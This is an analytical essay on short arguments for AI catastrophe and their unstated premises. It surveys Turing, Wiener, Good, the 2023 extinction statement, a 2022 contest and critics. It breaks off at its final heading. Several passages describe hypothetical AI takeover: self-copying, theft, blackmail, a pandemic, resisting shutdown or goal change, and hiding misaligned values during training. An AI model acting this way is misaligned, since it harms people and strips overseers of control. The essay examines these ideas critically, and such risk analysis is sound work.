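# Short Versions of the Case for AI Catastrophe

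## What the short cases are and what they shorten

The case for AI catastrophe is the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Philosophers and computer scientists have made it at book length, but most people encounter it in a much shorter form, such as a sentence in the news or a comparison in a talk. Here, a "short case" is any version between one sentence and about a page long.

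Four examples show the range. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, says of a robot sent on an errand, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An entrant in a 2022 writing contest asked readers to imagine ants that invent human beings and tell them to make lots of food. The humans start a farm, water the crops and drown the colony. Another entrant described a program that learned to play Tetris and, when it was about to lose, paused the game permanently.

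The signed sentence gives no reasons, and Russell's line gives a reason but no conclusion. The ants are an analogy, and the Tetris program is a real but harmless example. Readers who come away worried from any of these have filled in much of the reasoning themselves, and they fill in roughly the same argument each time.

### The longer argument

In plain steps it goes like this:

1. People will build very capable AI.
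2. Some of these systems will pursue goals.
3. Those goals will differ from ours.
4. The systems will be able to prevail when the goals conflict.

If all four claims hold, humanity loses control of its future and may not survive. Anyone who rejects one of them can reject this argument for that conclusion.

At step 1, people usually mean superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all tasks that matter for getting results in the world. A system that could run a drug company better than all its managers, chemists and lawyers would count, but a chess program would not, however well it played. AI Impacts (2022), a research project that collects the component claims of the argument, judged that superhuman AI is very likely to arrive at some point and that knowledge of the danger is unlikely to remove the economic incentive to build it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020),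 a book on threats to humanity's survival, relies on a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50 percent chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord wisely took this as a sign of what experts found plausible rather than as a date, since the survey predates today's language models.

Step 2 concerns goal-directed systems, or agents, which choose actions because they lead toward some outcome. A chess program is an agent in a small way, because it picks moves that lead to checkmate, but a pocket calculator is not. Ord expects agents to come from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for some results and not for others. With enough intelligence and experience, such a system becomes very good at steering its surroundings into whatever states bring high reward.

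Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Suppose a hospital tells a system to cut waiting times. An aligned system would find ways to treat patients sooner rather than strike names off the list. Ord argues that neither of the two obvious ways to give a system a goal yet works for human values as a whole. Designers can write the goal down, but our values are too subtle to specify by hand. The system can instead infer the goal from watching people, but nobody knows how to recover all of a person's values that way, and people disagree with each other. Some developers will not try to give their systems human values, because they will be building them to win wars or maximize profits.

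The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A system could be brilliant at chemistry and persuasion and use both to get blades of grass counted. The thesis is the standard answer to the hope that a sufficiently clever system would see that its goal was a mistake and drop it, since a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it. But the thesis concerns only which minds are possible, not how likely a laboratory is to produce a bad one, so step 3 also needs the claim that alignment is hard in practice.

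Neighbors can want different things and still get along, so a difference in goals isn't enough to create conflict either. On this argument, the conflict comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reason for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A robot sent for coffee and a program set to prove theorems have very different goals, but neither can finish if someone switches it off. Ord adds that an agent would have reason to resist changes to its goal, since it would then achieve less of what it now pursues, and to hide all this for as long as humans could still interfere.

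That gives the system a motive, but step 4 also requires the means. Ord sketches one route, in which the system copies itself onto thousands of insecure computers, takes over millions more, steals money, and then pays or blackmails people to act for it. Criminals of ordinary intelligence have already done each of these things, and none of them requires robots. Ord admits that the last stage, from something like a rich criminal gang to control of the world, is more speculative. He calls AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", and defends including it by arguing that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one.

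### From Turing to a single sentence

Several of the best-known short cases are older than the long argument, so calling them shortened versions is a little misleading as history. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of the early ideas and found that they grew gradually over many decades as they passed from one writer to the next. The timeline begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 foresaw machines holding "the real supremacy over the world" and recommended destroying them all.

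Alan Turing put the matter more calmly in 1951. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip our own powers, and that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from that year, in which Turing allowed that we might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even then we should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. Turing goes straight from the machines' greater ability to their taking control, and he doesn't discuss their goals in either remark.

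In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, compared machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win by the game's scoring even as the country is lost. Wiener therefore wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

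That clause makes sense when quoted alone, but in the article it depends on a condition. Wiener was writing about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that we lack the information to intervene before they finish. They need not be smarter than we are. Wiener's argument therefore differs from Turing's, since it relies heavily on speed where other versions rely on superior intelligence, and it is arguably the easier of the two to defend.

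The statistician I. J. Good wrote the most quoted paragraph in the field, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

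People have since shortened this short case again. Gizmodo points out that writers who quote the paragraph often drop the proviso about control, and almost always ignore the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." That sentence, which also begins Good's abstract, shows that he favored building the machine soon. The missing proviso matters even more, because without it the sentence it belongs to becomes a promise of leisure instead of a warning.

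Good filled in other steps elsewhere. In a 1959 paper that Muehlhauser cites, Good had already written that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 Good discussed the power switch, writing that a machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. By then most of the long argument had been written down, but not in one place.

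Ord makes the case in thirteen pages, but its core fits on less than one. Ord argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees, decide their own future because of their mental abilities. If we create something that surpasses those abilities in almost every domain, we will no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. Without a very good plan for keeping control, we should then expect to lose our place as the most powerful beings too. Ord adds that this might not be much cause for concern on its own, since there are many ways we might hope to keep control. The short version is therefore not enough to make the case, which is why the pages on alignment follow.

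The 2023 statement is the most shortened, since it contains none of the four steps. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that its brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), says the hope is to open up discussion of the most severe risks. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble explaining the statement's brevity was more than twice as long as the statement itself. People can sign such a sentence for incompatible reasons, which makes signatures easier to collect. Those signatures are evidence of a kind, but the statement gives a critic no premise to examine.

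### The 2022 competition

A year earlier, the same organization ran the AI Safety Arguments Competition to collect a large number of short cases. It offered $20,000 in prizes for one-liners of 25 words or fewer and for paragraphs of any length, aimed at policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers. Entries did not have to be original. The Center for AI Safety had 29 volunteers screen the more than 800 entries, checked those that passed, and published roughly the top tenth in August 2022.

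The ants and the Tetris program came from this contest. So did a dilemma for people who aren't worried about AI: either you believe that progress in AI will stop, or you believe "that code will stop having bugs". Software has always had bugs and humanity has survived them, so the argument depends on an unstated claim that bugs in a very capable system would be far more serious. One participant asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for one-liners and thought the results were decent.

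Another entry combined Good's paragraph with a remark by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the Center for AI Safety confirmed that Legg's remark was part of a winning submission. Legg recalled that ten or twelve years earlier, people in the field would roll their eyes at artificial general intelligence, and said that fewer of them do every year. He was talking about whether such AI is possible, which is step 1, but the entrant offered his remark as a sign that more people now share Good's worry about control. A researcher can take the possibility of such AI seriously and still think it will be safe.

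Almost at once, one reader complained that the contest was "epistemically absolutely awful" because it paid for convincing arguments whether or not they were true, paid for only one side, and asked for one-liners. The reader granted that it might be worth doing anyway, and suggested rewarding fast, memorable explanation instead of persuasion. Others proposed spending half the money on arguments against, or paying for refutations of the entries. Some defended the contest bluntly, saying that every movement hires people to write slogans and that time was short.

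The organizers replied that they would reject misleading entries and wanted "the subset of sound arguments that are also effective". One added that the prizes didn't have to reward both sides, because the purpose was outreach and not a debate about whether the risk was real. Another was open to admitting both sides.

I find the reply only half convincing. If the judges could pick out sound arguments, the one-sidedness would hardly matter, because a sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. But only a complete argument can be sound, and 25 words are seldom enough for one. A judge can check a one-liner for false statements, but can't check the premises it leaves out. It is also unclear how well the contest measured effectiveness. The organizers had planned to test entries on each audience, but when a reader asked for a ranking of the published ones, they said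 they did not have enough data.

### Six kinds of short case

The short cases in circulation fall into six kinds, according to what they offer in place of the full argument.

| Kind | Example | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | Russell's line about the coffee | Most of the four steps |
| Numbered steps | The four-step list above | Support for each step |
| Analogy | The ants that invent humans | A reason to think AI is similar in the respect that matters |
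| Appeal to experts | The one-sentence statement of 2023 | The experts' own reasons |
| Incident | The Tetris program that paused the game | A reason to expect worse from stronger systems |
| Official phrase | "Loss of control" in a government declaration | A definition, including how severe the loss is and whether it can be reversed |

Many short cases belong to more than one kind. The entry that paired Good with Legg combines a set of steps with an appeal to experts, and the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI with a trivial goal, circulates both as an analogy and as a slogan. It helps to assess the parts separately, because an objection to one may not affect the other. For example, showing that Legg's remark is irrelevant does not refute Good's reasoning about machines that design machines.

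## The unstated premises in "minds smarter than us that we cannot steer"

One of the shortest cases for AI catastrophe is that companies are building minds smarter than us that we cannot steer. Unlike the 2023 statement, it includes a reason to worry. But it covers only the minds' ability and our lack of control. It leaves out the premises that these minds would have goals, that their goals would conflict with ours, and that they would defeat us, and it doesn't state a conclusion.

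An argument can work without stating its conclusion. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a chapter on analyzing arguments, gives the example of an advertisement that says the bigger the burger, the better the burger, and the burgers are bigger at Burger King. Anyone who accepts both claims has to accept the unstated conclusion that Burger King's burgers are better. But someone could agree with every word of "minds smarter than us that we cannot steer" and still expect to get along with the machines, as many parents get along with clever teenagers they can't control. The slogan leads to catastrophe only with hidden premises, claims an argument depends on but does not state.

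### How to supply a missing premise

One mechanical way to fill the gap is to add the premise that if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) discusses this added premise, which the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst called the "logical minimum". For the slogan, it would be "If we build minds smarter than us that we cannot steer, we will die or permanently lose our power over the future." Adding it makes the argument valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but this doesn't help, because anyone who doubted the argument will doubt the new premise for the same reasons.

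*Unstated Premises* (Burke 1985) shows that a critic who looks for the most plausible missing premise will always end up with the logical minimum. Any premise that makes the argument valid entails that minimum, and a claim can't be more plausible than something we know it entails. Burke takes a more useful distinction from Robert Ennis, who separated the assumptions an argument needs from the assumptions its author actually used. To find the second kind, we ask which belief best explains why this person argued this way.

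People who use the slogan probably assume something general, such as "the smarter side decides what happens". Van Eemeren and Grootendorst call such a premise the "pragmatic optimum". It is more informative than the logical minimum but much easier to attack, and attacking it can be unfair. In an example from *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?*, Tony argues that Max can fly because bats can fly, and Bob replies that Max's wings are torn. Bob can still believe that bats can fly. Similarly, a critic could agree that smarter beings usually get their way but deny that an AI would if it owned nothing and nobody took its orders.

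*The Problem of Missing Premises* warns that adding enough premises can make any argument valid, so a valid reconstruction is no evidence that the speaker meant it. We need to compare the reconstruction with what people who use the slogan say when they explain it at greater length.

### The slogan as a valid argument

With the gaps filled, the argument looks like this:

1. People will build AI systems that can get results even when humans oppose them.
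2. These systems will have lasting goals and will act on them.
3. The goals will be wrong, in the sense that people would reject them if they understood them.
4. The error will be large enough that the systems do best by taking control from humans.
5. Nobody will correct or stop the systems before they do so.
6. Once humans have lost control, they will die or never get it back.

It follows that humanity will die or permanently lose control over its future. In the list, "smarter" means getting results against opposition, "minds" means having lasting goals, and "cannot steer" means having the wrong goals. The slogan doesn't mention how large the error is, that it goes uncorrected, or that the loss is permanent.

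Someone who thinks catastrophe *will* happen needs all six claims to be true. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, comes close to this position. It predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Someone who thinks only that catastrophe *could* happen needs all six claims to be possible together.

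Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a short answer of his own on a podcast episode, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Developers grow AIs rather than craft them, Soares said, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. If the AIs become much smarter and still have "weird alien drives", they will rearrange the world for their own purposes, "and we die as a side effect". Soares then worried that this was too abstract, and divided it into five questions:

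- How do AIs get smarter?
- Can these AIs get smarter?
- Why would they want weird things?
- Given that they want weird things, why would they kill us?
- How would they kill us?

These questions match most of the list, which is some evidence that the reconstruction is fair. But they assume that AIs will want things at all, and none of them is about why nobody would stop the AIs in time.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* does state that premise. Its version assumes that people will take no further special action against the risk, because the argument is meant to help us decide whether to act. That assumption is sensible for making the decision but would be a poor one for predicting what will happen.

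### When "smarter" means "wins"

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an online essay, avoids most of these premises by redefining "intelligence". It traces the word to Latin words for "choose between" and takes it to mean whatever lets you choose what happens despite barriers or active opposition. Under this definition, building something more intelligent than all humans means giving up control to it, and the author writes that "there are no extra argument steps necessary".

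The argument is valid, but the definition makes the first premise much harder to establish. We usually judge how intelligent something is by how well it learns, reasons and solves problems. On the new definition, a laboratory could build a machine that was better at science than every scientist and still not know whether it had built a greater intelligence, because that would depend on who would win a fight.

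The essay's comparison with children depends on what "smarter" means. It argues that giving up control to something smarter should be relatively normal, because children have generally been smarter than their parents on the measures we have. But a ten-year-old who outscores both parents on a test is still under their control. Smarter people, as measured by tests, often don't decide what happens, and the essay partly admits this when it complains that the smartest people probably aren't in charge. If being smarter instead means deciding what happens, then children aren't smarter than their parents until they take over. Parents also usually survive when their children do take over.

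The essay also has an argument that doesn't depend on the definition. In Dota 2, a competitive game between two teams of five, ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player has about 2,000. By the author's estimate, each extra 1,500 points in one player's rating triples the team's odds of winning. The best players are eight such steps above average, which gives odds of 3^8 to 1, or 6,561 to 1. This is a fair point about experts and amateurs, but the essay is supposed to show that an AI need only be *slightly* better than us, and eight steps is a large gap. With a one-step advantage, the odds are three to one, so the weaker team still wins a quarter of its games.

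Both teams also start a game of Dota on equal terms. *Intelligence risk and distance to endgame* gives the example of a chess player who is virtually certain to lose an ordinary game to the computer Deep Blue, but almost certain to beat it in a rook ending. A good enough starting position can make up for a huge difference in skill, and humanity starts with control of the factories, the armies and the off switches.

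Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky of a similar trick in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book defines intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer objects that the ability to predict often exists without the ability to steer. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. The reviewer argues that if intelligence includes steering by definition, the book has assumed its conclusion.

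The charge works against the essay, but only partly against the book. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition doesn't determine *where* an intelligent machine would steer, which they argue separately. But it does make it easy to skip the factual question of whether companies are building machines that steer at all. The reviewer thinks they mostly aren't, arguing that language models only predict text and that the parts of AI agents that plan and set goals are ordinary, interpretable software. That was already out of date in 2025. As Soares explained to Clearer Thinking, developers now have models write out long chains of reasoning and reinforce the chains that reach the right answer. Models trained this way learn to get results as well as to predict text.

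If "smarter" has its ordinary meaning, anyone making the argument must also show that intelligence brings power. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives several reasons for doubt. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is a modest advantage. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean, because most human power comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over generations. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it.

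These are good reasons not to fear a single machine somewhat smarter than a person, but much weaker reasons not to fear millions of copies that share what they learn. Grace's own best guess is that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing our accumulated knowledge and coordinating. If so, the important quantities are how much thinking the AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own goals rather than the tasks people gave them.

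### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different complaint about the word. They reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true if read charitably, but that the two use "intelligence" in different senses. The first is about *general* intelligence, the whole range of what human minds can do, only more of it. The second is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. If so, the argument equivocates, and its premises only seem to connect.

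Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. General intelligence includes the ability to think about goals. Humans question their goals, change them and act on the new ones, so a mind far better than ours at everything should be able to do the same. Instrumental intelligence, on the other hand, seems too narrow to be dangerous. Programs that play the board game Go are already superhuman, but they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to reason about the world outside the game and realize that it can't win if someone turns it off.

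Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A Go machine that can think like a general about its off switch should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They say it would be arbitrary to allow the machine one of these thoughts and not the other.

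Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go machine can consider whether some things are more important than Go, but until it changes its goal, it will judge them by whether they help it win at Go. By that standard, giving up Go is nearly always a bad idea. This is the reasoning behind Ord's point that an agent would resist changes to its goal, a tendency theorists call goal integrity. The machine could understand human ethics perfectly and not be moved by it, just as an atheist can know exactly what a religion forbids without feeling bound by it.

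A machine can sometimes serve its current goal by changing it. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to ruin the Go machine's chances forever unless it adopts a new goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, therefore distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, nearly any intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal in every environment. In the weak version, for nearly any such pair there is some environment where the two can be combined. The case for catastrophe needs only the weak version, plus a reason to think that our world is one of the environments where a bad goal would last.

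Häggström also admits that the reply would fail completely if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is skeptical, but concedes that part of the reply is circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal.

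The weakest part of the reply is its treatment of humans. Häggström suggests that we may be flexible about our goals because we are confused about what we want, and that a superintelligent machine would know its own goal clearly. But a machine trained on human writing could easily be confused too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values unrealistic, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That's a good reason not to treat intelligence and values as completely independent, but it isn't very reassuring, because values tied to intelligence can still be dangerous to us, as a tiger's are.

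Müller and Cannon have found a hidden premise, that a system able to rethink its goals won't rethink them in our favor. They have not shown that the premise is false, and one of their own remarks supports it. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might come to agree, in which case reflection would not protect us. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage, and they say they could well be wrong somewhere.

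### How wrong the goals would have to be

The word "minds" suggests beings that stick to their purposes. Grace agrees that companies will want systems that pursue goals, but doubts that they will want the dangerous kind. The dangerous kind is close to a utility maximizer, which always does whatever most advances one fixed measure of success. If one such machine has the goal of making everything red and another has the goal of making everything a cube, they will fight if there isn't enough energy for both projects, even though red cubes might seem to satisfy both.

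Other systems push toward a result without looking for every possible advantage. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could keep a house tidy for years without ever computing that locking the family out would keep the house tidier. AI Impacts points out that horses are only weakly goal-directed, and are probably worth more to us than horses that relentlessly optimized for something. Employers also often prefer people who follow the rules.

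The goals also have to be long-term. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't use that time to build up resources to invest in playing better. Humans rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train systems that do, although long-term goals might arise unintentionally.

"Cannot steer" is even more ambiguous. It may mean that we can't verify what a system's goals are, or that the goals are wrong. The first doesn't imply the second, just as a doctor who hasn't examined a patient doesn't know whether the patient is ill.

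Soares accepts half of this. When the Clearer Thinking interviewer pointed out how helpful chatbots have become, he replied that this isn't evidence either way. A model that cares about the right things would be helpful in training, but so would a model with strange drives that happen to overlap with the right things there. He therefore looks at cases where the two would behave differently. Chatbots have encouraged users who were becoming psychotic, even though the same models, when asked, answer that such a person needs sleep. This is decent evidence that training produces somewhat wrong goals, but not that they are wrong enough to be fatal.

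Soares expects small errors to grow, based on an analogy with evolution. A taste for sugar and fat kept our ancestors healthy, but once people had better technology, the same taste led them to make Oreos and Doritos. By this analogy, a small difference between what training rewards and what a creature wants can become a large one when the creature has more options.

Grace is more hopeful, because people's values already differ and so there must be some range of values that the rest of us can live with. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so that if you leave out boredom, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks terrible, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. People make that kind of mistake when they write a list from memory, and a system that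 learns from many examples is less likely to make it.

The faces show that AI can *learn* very accurately what we value, but not that it will adopt those values, just as the Go machine understands ethics without adopting them. Grace recognizes this danger, and says that a system that only pretends to share our values in training could have almost any others. The evolutionary analogy also has problems, since nobody could pause evolution, run tests and make changes. So this premise is still open, and more examples of good or bad behavior in training won't settle it.

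### Corporations

Grace also tests the argument as a whole by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals, such as revenue, that aren't the same as human welfare. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals, and large corporations can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future from us. They cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to cause our extinction. Reason similarly argues that markets predict and steer, and that nobody fully understands or controls them, yet they have produced prosperity rather than catastrophe.

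One reader discussing Grace's post in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* thought the argument about corporations was the weakest. It is a weak reason to relax, because a corporation is made of people who can quit, refuse or talk to a journalist, and it can't think much faster than they do. A superintelligent AI might have none of these limits.

But Grace already lists as a possible answer that corporations are made of humans, and replies that the argument then has to mention this. That seems right, and it's a serious problem for the slogan. In one sense a large corporation is a mind smarter than any of us that none of us can steer, and the slogan doesn't exclude it. Corporations and AI differ in how well other people can restrain them, so the slogan depends heavily on a premise it leaves out.

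### Who would stop it

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) is a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare, a publication on law and security. The three questions are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Soares's five questions don't include the last one, although the book's online supplement discusses it.

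Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where engineers may get no second chance. Kraus answers that analogies can also support the opposite conclusion, since nuclear weapons came from lethal explosives, while AI has so far come from comparatively harmless chat assistants. Kraus is optimistic mainly because AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system clever enough to be useful and well-behaved enough not to kill anyone.

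The book addresses whether the AI would succeed through the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus points out that people could make each step harder. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories that handle dangerous viruses could tighten security, and cheap AI models could monitor the powerful ones for signs of malice.

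The story is least convincing about the rest of the world. Sable is good enough at mathematics to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its developers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful regulations. A plague goes on for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks. They also argue that safety tests on weak systems tell us little about systems strong enough to kill everyone, just as tests on Earth can't guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus replies that the argument about testing holds only if there is a sharp break between the two kinds of system, and that if abilities grow gradually, each generation can help make the next one safer.

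Even if nobody stops the systems, it doesn't follow that we die. Soares thinks we would, because an AI that doesn't care about us will use the world's resources for its own ends. But Grace notes that hardly anyone tries to take over the universe to find romance, though it would presumably help. Taking over requires enormous effort, so whether it's worthwhile for an AI depends on how much easier it is for an AI than for us. Grace imagines superintelligent systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share more or less within the law. People buy huge amounts of stuff and wonder whether it's too much, but murdering all humans is never the best strategy for them.

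The argument depends on the loss of control being permanent, but not strictly on extinction, since permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe even if nobody died. A party that loses an election, by contrast, loses control of the government but can win it back four years later.

### The premises in 2026

The claim about ability has become much stronger in the year since Kraus's review. AI has solved several famous open problems in mathematics, so Sable's mathematical ability no longer sounds like fiction. These results show that AI can do some of the hardest thinking there is, but they are less evidence that it can get results against opposition, because proving a theorem involves no opponent. The claim about goals is somewhat stronger too, since AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though that is still very different from pursuing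 a goal for decades.

The evidence on whether people can correct mistakes in time is mixed. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, and if that continues, people will have less time to catch mistakes between one generation of models and the next. But developers and outside testers do some of the checks that Sable's developers skipped, although their methods for monitoring models are still imperfect.

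Recent evidence has done less to settle the claims about wrong goals. Current models misbehave, which supports the view that training leaves unwanted drives behind, but nobody has worked out how large an error in an AI's goals would be fatal. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether humans could regain control after losing it to AI.

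## Whether fewer premises make an argument stronger

The slogan about minds we cannot steer needed six premises when written out in full. Each premise is one more place where the argument can go wrong, but an argument with two premises is safer than one with six only if its readers have less to believe. Readers of the shorter argument often have to believe just as much, even though it is stated in fewer sentences.

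### Dropping, weakening and packing

The simplest way to shorten an argument is to drop a premise it doesn't need. Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, doesn't assume that AI will become conscious or hate its makers, as dangerous machines usually do in films, because a very capable system that wants something different from us, and acts on it, would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything. *The Basic Case For Doom*, a blog post, likewise doesn't depend on whether an AI has goals in some deep sense, because an AI that pursues long-term tasks with superhuman efficiency is dangerous either way. Someone who is sure that machines can never be conscious can accept both versions.

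Removing a premise strengthens an argument only if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, the premise becomes a hidden one that the reader still has to believe to accept the conclusion.

A writer can also argue for a weaker conclusion. Arguing that humanity will lose control, rather than that everyone will die, doesn't require showing that an AI would kill us. *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* argues for an even weaker conclusion, a "prima facie case for worry", meaning a reason to worry until someone shows otherwise. The post lists three unsettled questions: what human intelligence is, whether AI is enough like it, and whether nuclear and biological weapons are really products of intelligence. It argues that there is a risk because nobody can be confident of the answers and some possible answers are alarming. Readers can follow this reasoning without accepting any particular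 answer, but it doesn't show how worried they should be.

Packing several claims into one sentence is different, because the reader has to believe everything that the longer version contained. The forum user veedrac, in *veedrac's shortform*, put five claims into one sentence:

- Superhuman AI is plausible.
- Capable systems necessarily have instrumental goals, which they pursue as steps toward other goals.
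- These instrumental goals tend to converge.
- Heavy selection for other goals is unlikely to preserve human preferences unless someone preserves them on purpose.
- Nobody knows how to make an AI hold a complex preference robustly.

Semicolons separate the claims in the original, so a reader can at least count them. The claims in the slogan about minds are harder to count because the word "minds" stands for both having lasting goals and acting on them.

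*The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* ("Yud" is Yudkowsky) warns against shortening public explanations of AI risk without thinking enough about the information in them. One way to make this mistake is to forget how little background a newcomer has. The right length depends on the reader as well as the argument. "Instrumental goals tend to converge" is only five words, but someone new to the idea needs a paragraph to understand it and perhaps another to believe it.

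Packing enough claims together produces an argument with a single premise: people will build an AI that kills everyone, so everyone will die. Like the logical minimum, this version doesn't help anyone who doubts the conclusion. The number of premises is therefore a poor measure of how much an argument assumes.

### What the premises guarantee

Probability gives a better measure. Take the uncertainty of a claim to be the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance that at least one premise is false can't be greater than the separate chances added together. Therefore:

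*uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises*

Suppose an argument has four premises and someone gives each a probability of 0.9. Each uncertainty is 0.1, so the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most 0.4, and its probability is at least 0.6.

Suppose each of the four premises fails in ten of a hundred equally likely futures. If no two premises ever fail together, at least one fails in forty futures and all four hold in the other sixty. If all four fail in the same ten futures, they all hold in the other ninety. The result falls between these two if the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true doesn't change how likely the others are. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.656.

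Premises about AI are rarely independent. A discovery that makes AI much more capable may also make it harder to control, for example. The general rule handles this by using conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of each premise given that the earlier ones are true:

*P(all four) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)*

Multiplying the probabilities of independent premises gives the exact probability that they are all true, but only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, because the conclusion can be true for some other reason. If one premise is false, the argument fails, but people might still use AI to start a devastating war. Suppose the probability that all the premises are true is 0.656, and the conclusion would be true in a fifth of the cases where some premise fails. The total probability of the conclusion is then 0.656 + 0.2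 × 0.344, or about 0.725.

Dropping an unnecessary premise from the four raises the guaranteed minimum from 0.6 to 0.7, and the product for independent premises from 0.656 to 0.729. The conclusion is no more likely than before, but the shorter argument accounts for more of its probability. Weakening the conclusion produces a more probable claim, or at least an equally probable one, because every future in which AI kills everyone is also a future in which humanity has lost control.

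Merging premises into fewer sentences can make an argument seem stronger without making the premises any more likely to be true. Suppose a reader finds each of the four premises 90 percent likely, and a writer merges them into two sentences. The first says companies will build superhuman AI and it will have goals of its own, and the second says those goals will be wrong and nobody will stop it. If the premises are independent, each sentence has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the chance that both are true is still about 0.66. But the reader may give each sentence 90 percent because it sounds like a single claim, and so arrive at 0.81 for the whole argument, which is about 15 percentage points too high.

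### Strong premises for weak conclusions

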